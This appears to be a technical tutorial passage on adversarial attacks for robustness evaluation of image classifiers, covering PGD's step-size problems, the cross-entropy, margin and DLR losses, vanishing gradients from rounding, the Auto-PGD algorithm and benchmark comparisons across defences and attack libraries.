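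The gradient measurements are more reliable, and they support the opposite conclusion. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the version trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. So runs that followed very different paths ended with nearly the same robust accuracy at that limit. Durgule is right that a smooth-looking run can't replace counting the images the network still classifies correctly after the attack, though the evidence comes from one small network design and one dataset.

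### Three weaknesses

Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to the way it handles its steps, and they name three faults.

PGD uses a fixed step size, which does not guarantee convergence even on a convex problem, where there are no false peaks or valleys to get stuck in. The one-pixel loss above is such a problem, with a single peak, and PGD still bounced around it forever. A smaller α would keep PGD closer to the peak but take longer to get there, and the best compromise differs between networks. The next table shows robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts. One network is from Mądry's group, and the others are defences that Shafahi and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Mustafa and colleagues published in 2019.

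| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

The step size hardly matters for the network from Mądry's group, but testing Zhang and Wang's defence with the usual small steps would have overestimated its robust accuracy by more than nine points. A step of 2ε can move a pixel value across its whole allowed range, so after every step each value with a nonzero gradient is at one end of that range. Croce and Hein suggest that this works as a kind of informed random search, which can work better than careful gradient ascent when a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for it.

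PGD also does not adapt to the number of steps available. It behaves the same way at step 10 whether the run has 20 steps or 1,000, so it cannot search widely early in a long run and then narrow the search towards the end. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps in all but the slowest runs, which did not end with better results. An evaluation with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50.

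Finally, PGD never checks whether its last step raised the loss. In the one-pixel example, the second step lowers the loss from +0.0095 to +0.0068, a clear sign that α is too large, but PGD keeps the same α. Auto-PGD uses this kind of information to decide when to halve its step size.

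## The loss function the gradient is taken from

Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failures to its loss as well as its step size. FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but they can use other losses, as can APGD and ACG.

Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD on three losses against 43 models trained to resist l∞ attacks. They ran each attack five times per image, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives the average robust accuracy. The PGD version shown has a step size of ε/4 and a momentum term, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Of the PGD versions they tried, this one most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

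| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin (CW) | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

APGD was stronger than PGD on every loss, by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR made a larger difference, about 5.5 points. Comparing PGD on the margin loss with APGD on cross-entropy would wrongly suggest that PGD is the better search method, so two attacks can be compared as search methods only if they use the same loss.

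### Three losses on four logits

The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities. The probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Let c be the correct class and w the leading wrong class, which is the wrong class with the highest logit at the current point. Let z_(1), z_(2) and so on be the logits in descending order. The three losses are then

cross-entropy = −log p_c = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_c

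margin = z_w − z_c

DLR = (z_w − z_c) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The margin loss is also called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a logit of 5 and three wrong classes logits of 3, 1 and 0. A second classifier gives the same logits multiplied by 10.

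| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 50, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0.000000002 |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If one classifier's logits are ten times another's on every input, the two make the same predictions and are equally robust, but only the DLR loss has the same value for both.

The margin and DLR losses are positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, since the same value can occur with a right or a wrong prediction.

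The losses also differ in which logits affect them. The next table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to each logit of the first classifier. A positive number means raising the logit raises the loss.

| Logit | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct class) | −0.138 | −1 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

Following the gradient of cross-entropy raises the logits of all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, whereas following that of the margin loss raises only the highest of them. The DLR loss can also be increased by lowering the third-highest logit, which doesn't bring the leading wrong class any closer to overtaking the correct one. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, lowering the 1 to 0 raises the DLR loss from −0.5 to −0.4, but the leading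 wrong class is still 2 behind. The denominator of the DLR loss can't use the second-highest logit instead of the third, because the loss would then equal −1 at every correctly classified point and have no gradient.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The derivative of cross-entropy is p_c − 1 with respect to the correct logit and p_i with respect to each wrong one. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

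∇CE = (p_c − 1)∇z_c + the sum over wrong classes of p_i∇z_i

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_c equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. Substituting this gives

∇CE = the sum over wrong classes of p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_c)

Each difference in brackets is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, and it is weighted by the wrong class's probability. The weights sum to 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability of the correct class, so the gradient approaches zero as p_c approaches 1. If p_c is 0.999999, for example, the weights sum to one millionth.

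A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so a very small gradient would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the step leaves the pixel unchanged.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate when this rounding happens. They use the margin between the correct logit and the log-sum-exp of the other logits, which is close to the correct logit's lead over the highest wrong one. Once this margin passes about 16.6, standard code using 32-bit numbers rounds p_c to exactly 1, and the correct-class term disappears. The wrong-class terms remain until the margin reaches about 88. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, p_c rounds to 1 at a margin of only 5.5.

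Barron and colleagues studied training, but an attack uses the same derivatives. If the lead is between the two cut-offs, the attack would follow a distorted gradient that raises the wrong logits and ignores the correct one. The second classifier above, with a lead of 20, is in this range. Multiplying the original logits by 100 instead would give a lead of 200, and the whole gradient would be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) also traces zero gradients to rounding, in both 32-bit arithmetic and TensorFloat-32, a less precise format that PyTorch uses on some hardware.

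### Rescaling the logits

If large logits (the inputs to softmax) cause the problem, dividing them by a constant before computing the loss should fix it. Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) used this method against defensive distillation, an early defence that made the logits larger. With this and two other small changes, a standard attack made the network predict the attacker's chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images.

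Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale more directly on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss for 1,000 test images, with ε = 0.031 and the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every component of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits left the network's predictions unchanged but gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

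Their other tests of this network show the same problem. On cross-entropy, APGD and six versions of PGD all left a robust accuracy of 78.94%, against a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The PGD step sizes ranged from ε/10 to 2ε, but changing the step size has no effect when the gradient is zero.

An attacker who rescales has to find a suitable factor, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) points out. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, test a loss that chooses the factor automatically. It divides the logits by the current gap between the two highest and then applies cross-entropy. On the network from Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD gave these results:

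| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | 40.15% |
| Margin | 40.07% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the gain from rescaling to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for this network, but they also report smaller gains on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For one large CIFAR-10 network, rescaling lowered the robust accuracy from 67.96% to 65.96%. Rounding may not be the main reason there, because rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. In the four-logit example, the leading wrong class has 84% of the wrong-class weight in the cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to nearly 100%, while dividing them by 1,000 gives the three wrong classes almost equal shares. Rescaled cross-entropy is therefore partly a different loss, even with exact arithmetic.

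### From 89% to zero

The most extreme case in Croce and Hein's tests is a CIFAR-10 network from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Its training loss is the squared distance between the network's features for an image and a fixed centre for the correct class. The network applies softmax only at test time.

The network's clean accuracy is 93.52%. With ε = 8/255, one run of APGD on cross-entropy reduced this to 89.48%, and five runs reduced it to 85.58%. Judged by the single run, the network would have ranked as the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study by almost ten points. Five runs of APGD on the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 0.49%, and the targeted version of that loss reduced it to 0.00%.

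The failure probably occurs because training without softmax doesn't keep the logits in a range where softmax leaves a usable gradient. The margin loss also avoids softmax, and PGD was nearly as successful with it as APGD was with DLR. The next table compares this network with four others under the PGD with momentum described above. Wang and Zhang's network and the one from Carmon and colleagues are defences from 2019.

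| Network | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.79% | 60.69% | 60.82% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |

Each loss works best on at least one network. Cross-entropy is slightly better than the others on the network from Mądry's group, where its gradient works normally. Its average is much worse largely because it fails badly on a minority of defences.

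Croce and Hein prefer DLR to the margin loss because DLR fails less badly. For each model, they compared the lowest robust accuracy that any version of PGD or APGD reached with each loss. The margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy is still useful against randomised defences, whose predictions can change from one pass to the next. An adversarial example that barely succeeds on one pass may fail on another, but maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the first success. APGD on cross-entropy beat APGD on untargeted DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such defences.

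### Nine target classes in turn

The losses so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong class t. Croce and Hein's targeted DLR loss is

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_c) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because the old one would make the loss constant whenever t was the third-highest class. In the four-logit example, the new denominator is 4.5, and the loss is −0.44, −0.89 or −1.11 depending on which wrong class is the target. If the loss becomes positive, class t has a higher logit than the correct class, so the prediction is wrong even if a third class has the highest logit.

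Croce and Hein run APGD on this loss nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100.

Targeting one wrong class at a time can help an attack even when any error counts as success. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows why, using a linear classifier with one input value and three classes. Raising the input brings the first wrong class closer to the correct one, but not close enough to overtake it within the limit. Lowering the input lets the second wrong class overtake it. The margin loss uses whichever wrong class scores highest, so it rises in both directions, and a run that starts on the upper side moves to the upper end, where the attack fails. In this example, two margin-loss runs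 from random starts succeed 75% of the time, while one run for each wrong class always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear classifier with a convex feasible region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). In their simulation of a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two runs on the margin loss broke 96.16% of the inputs that an attack could break, but only 92.39% of those for which just one wrong class could be reached. The theorem does not extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues construct examples where the untargeted attack does better.

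Targeting usually makes the attack stronger. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs of APGD with five untargeted ones, both using DLR losses. The targeted attack left a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gap was mostly between one and four percentage points, but it exceeded 11 points for three CIFAR-10 models and was largest for one where the untargeted attack left 48.41% and the targeted attack 35.93%. The exception was a defence that makes the classifier's output discontinuous.

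On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker for six of nine models, stronger for two and equal for one, with gaps of at most 1.41 points. Gowal and colleagues found a similar exception on an MNIST network from Mądry's group, where a carefully tuned untargeted PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and their targeted attack reduced it to 88.36%. Mądry and colleagues' restarts showed that results on that network depend heavily on the starting point. Giving each target only one start may therefore weaken the attack there more than targeting strengthens it.

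The comparison gave one side more computation, since nine runs of 100 iterations use 1.8 times as many gradients as five such runs. The extra runs could explain some of the advantage on CIFAR-10, though it would be unusual for restarts alone to add five points with less than twice the computation.

### Changing the loss during a run

If different losses fail on different images, an attack could use more than one. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between losses within a run of PGD. Combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points compared with single-loss PGD. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises up to eight losses together.

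*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) uses a simpler combination. Its Variant A takes the gradient of cross-entropy in APGD's initialisation phase, then switches to untargeted DLR for the main loop. Variant A+ adds a few steps at the start of the main loop that push each image away from its tenth-ranked class, and switches to ordinary DLR once those classes stop changing much between steps.

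The table shows the robust accuracy of four wide residual networks under l∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. The untargeted attacks had one run of 100 steps. Times are for the whole test on one GPU.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 68.27% | 37.43% |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 66.21% | 32.52% |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 39.00% | 65.11% | 31.44% |
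| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 38.94% | 64.72% | 31.40% |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 38.81% | 64.02% | 31.28% |
| Time, Variant A+ | 275 s | 215 s | 742 s | 648 s |
| Time, targeted APGD | 1,938 s | 1,241 s | 4,965 s | 3,294 s |

Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 of the 12 models, and within 0.7 on the network for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With one run, A+ took between an eighth and a fifth of the time that targeted APGD took. On the four models where A+ had five runs, targeted APGD took less than twice as long as A+.

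Surprisingly, changing the loss for the initialisation alone has a measurable effect. This is probably because APGD's first step can move a pixel value across its whole allowed range, so the first gradient largely determines where the search begins.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results support mixing the two losses more clearly than they support either one as the starting loss. They conclude that cross-entropy is better for initialisation, because the reverse order, DLR followed by cross-entropy, was weaker than Variant A. But on all eight models where they tried the reverse order, it was stronger than using cross-entropy throughout, so DLR was the better start when the main loop used cross-entropy. All 12 models are robust networks on which cross-entropy works reasonably well, so the hybrid remains untested on networks like Pang and colleagues', where the choice of loss matters most.

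## Auto-PGD: momentum and a step size that adapts

PGD's user has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can go unnoticed. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes tests on cybersecurity classifiers in which PGD was weaker than FGSM, the single-step attack it is supposed to improve on, because PGD's step size was set to a conventional 0.01. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased and overtook FGSM at about 0.05.

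Croce and Hein designed APGD to choose the step size automatically. The user still picks the loss and the limit ε, but the only setting that controls the search is the number of iterations.

### One run, line by line

APGD keeps PGD's sign step and projection, but adds momentum, an adaptive step size and a record of the best point so far. Under an l∞ limit, a run works as follows:

1. Choose a starting point in the feasible region, compute its loss and gradient, and set the step size η to 2ε.
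2. Take one ordinary PGD step. Store whichever of the two points has the higher loss as the best so far.
3. Find the point z that PGD would move to next: z = Π(x + η · sign(∇L(x))).
4. Combine that move with the previous one: x_next = Π(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev)).
5. If the loss at the new point is the highest so far, store the point as the new best.
6. At certain steps, called checkpoints, test two conditions. If either holds, halve η and go back to the best point.
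7. Return to step 3 until the iteration budget runs out.

The 0.75 in step 4 is the momentum coefficient, which Croce and Hein call α. APGD makes three quarters of the move PGD would make and adds a quarter of its last move. The resulting point can fall outside the feasible region even though z is inside it, so APGD projects a second time.

If APGD starts at the original image, the projection cuts its first step from 2ε to ε, so that step is the same as FGSM's.

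In the one-pixel example from the section on PGD, the loss 2δ − 100δ² peaks at δ = 2.55/255. With ε = 8/255, Auto-PGD's first step size is 16/255.

| Step | Change δ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8/255 | −0.0357 |
| 2 | −2/255 | −0.0218 |
| 3 | 3/255 | +0.0097 |
| 4 | −4/255 | −0.0560 |
| 5 | 3.25/255 | +0.0092 |

At step 2 the slope is negative, so PGD with this step size would jump from 8/255 to −8/255, a move of −16/255. APGD takes three quarters of that move, −12/255, and adds a quarter of its previous move, which was 8/255. It ends up at (8 − 12 + 2)/255 = −2/255.

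The run then oscillates between about −3.4/255 and 3.4/255. These oscillations are no better than PGD's, but APGD has stored the point from step 3, which is already slightly better than the best point PGD found with a step of 2/255. At the first checkpoint, APGD will return to that stored point and continue with a smaller step.

### Two kinds of momentum

Momentum was not new to adversarial attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, had already added it to BIM, and called the result MI-FGSM. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

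g_next = μ · g + ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖₁

x_next = x + (ε/T) · sign(g_next)

T is the number of steps, and ‖∇L(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Dividing by this sum keeps a few steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, which gives every past gradient the same weight as the current one.

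*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies this as heavy-ball momentum, a standard optimisation method. In ordinary gradient ascent with a fixed step size, accumulating gradients is equivalent to reusing the last displacement, because each displacement is a multiple of the accumulated gradient. The two are no longer equivalent once the sign function and the projection are applied.

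MI-FGSM adds up the gradients before taking the sign, so every pixel value with a nonzero total moves by the full step. APGD takes the sign first and then mixes the resulting move with the previous one, so a pixel value can move by less. APGD's momentum also uses only the displacement that remains after projection, so a pixel value held at the edge of its range builds up no momentum, whereas MI-FGSM would keep adding to its total.

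APGD also has a much shorter memory than MI-FGSM. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value points upwards for five steps and then downwards, always with the same normalised size. When the gradient turns, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 has accumulated five times that size, so it moves the value upwards four more times, pauses, then turns back. APGD turns back immediately. If its last move was a full step upwards, its next is half a step downwards (−0.75 + 0.25), provided the value stays away from the edges of its range.

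The long memory suits the purpose of MI-FGSM, which is to make adversarial examples that also fool other models. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, then tried the altered images on Inception v4. Momentum raised the share that fooled the second network from 22.8% to 48.8%. On the attacked networks themselves, momentum changed success rates by at most 0.1 percentage points across four networks. All of these rates were above 98%, so the undefended networks were too easy to fool to show whether momentum makes a white-box attack stronger.

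### When the step size halves

Croce and Hein place the first checkpoint after 22% of the iteration budget. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, this gives checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

Under Condition 1, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Three quarters of 22 is 16.5, so at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. In the one-pixel example only 11 do, so APGD halves the step size to 8/255 and returns to δ = 3/255.

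The table gives the number needed in each interval. Its last column shows how fast the step size would fall for ε = 8/255 if APGD halved it every time.

| Checkpoint | Steps in the interval | Steps that must raise the loss | Step size after halving every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5/255 |
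| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625/255 |

This is a demanding test. If each step independently had an even chance of raising the loss, the probability that at least 17 of 22 steps would raise it is less than 1%. A run therefore keeps a large step size only while the loss is rising steadily.

Condition 1 ignores how much the loss rises or falls. Suppose the loss rises a little on four steps, drops back on the fifth, and then repeats this pattern. At least 15 of the 19 steps in the second interval would raise the loss, so condition 1 would not halve the step size, even though the run was making no overall progress. Condition 2 covers this case. It holds if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and APGD did not halve the step size at that checkpoint. The second requirement gives a new step size more time to produce an improvement, although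 condition 1 can still halve it sooner.

Going back to the best point matters because a smaller step makes the search more local. Without the return, APGD would refine its current point, which in the one-pixel example could be −3.4/255. The published algorithm does not reset the momentum when it makes this jump, so the next step includes a quarter of the distance from an earlier point to the best one. Croce and Hein do not discuss this.

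Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, implements APGD with two small differences from the published rules. It halves the step size even when exactly 75% of steps raise the loss. With 100 iterations, this matters only in the 16-step interval. It also never applies condition 2 at the first checkpoint. When it returns to the best point, it reuses the gradient stored for that point, so it needs no extra pass through the network.

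APGD's original settings are still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes APGD with a first step of 2ε and a threshold of 75%, and ACG uses the same step-size rule. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also kept this rule when they improved APGD by switching losses.

### Exploring first, refining later

APGD starts with a large step size, which lets it move across the feasible region and compare distant points. At the checkpoints it can reduce the step size, which shifts the run towards climbing to the nearest local maximum. Because the checkpoints are set as percentages of the iteration budget, a longer run explores for longer.

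The first checkpoint comes after 6 steps with a budget of 25 iterations, and after 220 with a budget of 1,000. By step 100, a run with a budget of 100 may have halved its step size eight times, while a run with a budget of 1,000 is still taking steps of 2ε. The longer run will usually have the lower loss at that moment because it has not yet refined anything, but it has sampled many more places and so has a better chance of finding a high peak to refine later.

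Croce and Hein ran APGD with six budgets between 25 and 1,000 iterations. They used 1,000 test images and two sets of adversarially trained networks, one from Mądry's group and one trained with TRADES, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the cross-entropy loss rose more slowly but ended higher. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with the same momentum and any of seven fixed step sizes, and it almost always reduced robust accuracy further.

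They then repeated the comparison with PGD without momentum. On MNIST, its loss was significantly lower and its robust accuracy was worse than with momentum. Otherwise the two versions behaved similarly.

### Results on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 l∞ models from the section on losses. The PGD versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum.

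The second column of the table shows the number of models on which APGD reduced robust accuracy at least as much as the best of the six PGD versions. The last column shows APGD's average advantage over the PGD version that most often did best, which uses momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | APGD at least as strong as every PGD version | Average advantage over the single PGD version |
|---|---|---|
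| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 0.84 points |
| Margin (CW) | 37 of 43 | 0.96 points |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 1.94 points |

With the cross-entropy loss, APGD was strictly better than PGD on 30 models, tied on 2 and worse on 11. The comparison gives PGD an advantage because it uses the best of six PGD settings for each model, and someone testing a new defence would not know the best setting in advance.

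The averages overstate APGD's typical gain. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD's median advantage over the single PGD version was 0.25 percentage points. The advantage was between 1.9 and 8.9 points on seven models and averaged 0.23 points on the other 36. So on a typical adversarially trained network, PGD with a sensible step size is almost as strong as APGD. The main benefit of APGD is protection against the occasional model on which a usual step size fails badly. For example, the defence by Mustafa and colleagues had 13.33% robust accuracy under the single PGD version and 4.48% under APGD.

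In the same results, adding momentum to PGD with a step of ε/4 and the cross-entropy loss lowers the average robust accuracy from 55.02% to 54.84%, or 0.18 points. Replacing the fixed step with APGD's rule, including the return to the best point, lowers it by another 0.84 points. Momentum has a larger effect on MNIST, where it lowers the average by about half a point.

### Where PGD won

In five of the eleven cross-entropy comparisons where APGD did worse, the gap was less than 0.1 points. The table shows the other six. All the networks are for CIFAR-10 except the last, which is for MNIST. The first three columns of results use cross-entropy, and the last column shows APGD's results with the targeted DLR loss instead.

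| Network | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, 2ε | APGD | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% | 37.29% |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% | 37.54% |
| Kim and Wang | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% | 35.93% |
| Wang and Zhang, first | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% | 33.61% |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% | 29.73% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 20.23% | 20.43% | 23.83% | 0.00% |

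PGD with a step size of 2ε sometimes beats APGD, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking. When gradients are masked, PGD's large steps act as an informed random search, which can work better than carefully increasing the loss. APGD also starts with a step size of 2ε, but reduces it when too few steps increase the loss.

That explanation leaves out the momentum term, which seems to matter more than the shrinking step. On the five CIFAR-10 networks, adding momentum to PGD at 2ε accounts for over four fifths of the gap between plain PGD and APGD. The likely reason is that plain PGD at 2ε keeps pixel values at the ends of their ranges, while momentum often leaves them in between, as at step 2 of the one-pixel example. Searching at the extremes may work better on these networks.

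The MNIST network does not fit the explanation. All six versions of PGD left it with a robust accuracy between 20.2% and 20.7%, so large steps gave no advantage, and APGD was still the weaker attack by more than three points.

On all six networks, changing APGD's loss strengthened the attack far more than going back to plain PGD would have. For Zhang and Wang's network, the measured robust accuracy is 4.7 points lower under PGD than under APGD with cross-entropy. APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowers it by another 20 points, though it uses nine runs per image instead of five.

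### Almost no difference under l2

Croce and Hein also tested six models trained to resist l2 attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Using three losses on each model gave 18 comparisons between APGD and the best of the six PGD versions. APGD was better in six, equal in seven and worse in five, and the gap never exceeded 0.05 percentage points.

Step size hardly affected PGD on these models either. For any one model and loss, the best and worst PGD versions were at most 0.4 points apart, which leaves little for an adaptive step size to improve. Six models are too few to show whether this holds for l2 attacks in general, and none of the six showed the severe failures that produced APGD's largest gains under l∞.

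### A challenge from fixed-step PGD

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) dispute that APGD is generally stronger than PGD with a fixed step size. They report that it often performs about the same or even worse. On ImageNet, the robust accuracy they measured with fixed-step PGD was typically within one percentage point of that from AutoAttack, which includes APGD.

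PGD can get stuck in cycles. Its next step depends only on the current point, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7, which means the update changed direction for about 15% of the pixel values at each step.

Doldo and colleagues use these cycles to save time by stopping PGD as soon as it revisits a point. This cuts the number of iterations by up to 96% and gives exactly the same robust accuracy as letting PGD continue. APGD can't use this shortcut because its next step also depends on its previous move and its current step size.

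Researchers disagree about whether escaping a cycle helps. Croce and Hein treat a cycle as a sign that the step size is too large. Doldo and colleagues point out that a smaller step may only bring the attack to a local maximum where the model is less confident but still correct. The loss would then rise, but robust accuracy would not change. All the cycles they found were on the boundary of the l∞ box, where PGD may be stepping toward a maximum outside the box.

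Croce and Hein's results partly support this view, since the median gain of 0.25 points is small enough that PGD could match APGD on ordinary robust networks. However, Doldo and colleagues have not shown that a single fixed step size is safe on defences with masked gradients. PGD's result on the network by Mustafa and colleagues depended heavily on the step size, and a user who tried only small steps would not have noticed this.

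### Short runs and faulty software

APGD needs enough iterations for its checkpoints to adapt the step size effectively. Liu and colleagues compared attacks at total budgets from 10 to 1,000 iterations on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. APGD improved fastest as the budget grew, but it was weak at 20 iterations or fewer and levelled off only after 500.

Their set-up exaggerates the weakness because they divided APGD's iterations among five runs for totals up to 100 and among ten runs above that. With a total of 20, each run had only four steps, and even with 500, each had only 50. The result is a good reason not to split a small budget into many restarts, but it doesn't show how one APGD run of 20 steps would perform.

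The default settings in Torchattacks have a similar problem. APGD runs once for ten steps, with a checkpoint after the second step and every step after that. Condition 1 is therefore checked over only one or two steps at a time, so a single step that fails to increase the loss halves the step size.

The choice of software library can affect an attack's performance more than the choice between PGD and APGD. Cinà and colleagues gave each implementation an optimality score, which is 100% if the implementation matches the best result any attack in their benchmark found for the model. The table shows l∞ scores for two models.

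| Implementation | PGD, model 1 | APGD, model 1 | PGD, model 2 | APGD, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's original code | – | 99.0% | – | 98.4% |
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | – | 94.6% | – |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | – | 97.9% | – |
| ART | 77.4% | 93.2% | 96.8% | 63.5% |
| Torchattacks | 88.6% | 66.0% | 97.8% | 63.2% |

The reliability of a robust accuracy measured with APGD depends on the implementation. The original APGD code beat every PGD implementation on both models, though on the second it led the best of them by only half a point. Torchattacks' APGD scored low, but the benchmark recorded one forward pass and no backward passes for it, so it never computed a gradient and its scores don't measure the algorithm's strength. ART's version did run, but on the second model it scored over 30 points below the same library's PGD.

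## Auto Conjugate Gradient: a direction built from past gradients

FGSM, PGD and APGD all take the sign of the current gradient, and APGD then mixes the resulting move with its previous one. ACG keeps APGD's step-size rule but takes the sign of a vector that combines the current gradient with the previous search direction. The formula for combining them comes from the conjugate gradient method, which mathematicians developed in the early 1950s to solve large systems of linear equations.

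### Why steepest ascent zigzags

Steepest ascent is the plainest way to use a gradient: move along it, compute a new one, and repeat. It can be very slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Take a loss with two inputs, u and v:

L = −½(u² + 9v²)

The peak is at u = v = 0, and the loss curves nine times as sharply along v as along u. This ratio is called the condition number, and a problem is ill-conditioned when its condition number is large. The loss surface is a long ridge, and the gradient usually points too much across the ridge and too little along it.

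Suppose each step uses an exact line search, stopping at the highest point on its line. At (9, 1) the gradient is (−9, −9), and the highest point in that direction is (7.2, −0.8), on the other side of the ridge. The gradient there is (−7.2, 7.2), at right angles to the first. This right angle always occurs, because the slope along a line is zero at the line's highest point. Steepest ascent therefore keeps crossing the ridge, and each step removes only a fifth of the remaining distance to the peak. With a condition number of 100 and an equally bad starting point, each step would remove about 2%, and removing nine tenths of the distance would take 116 steps.

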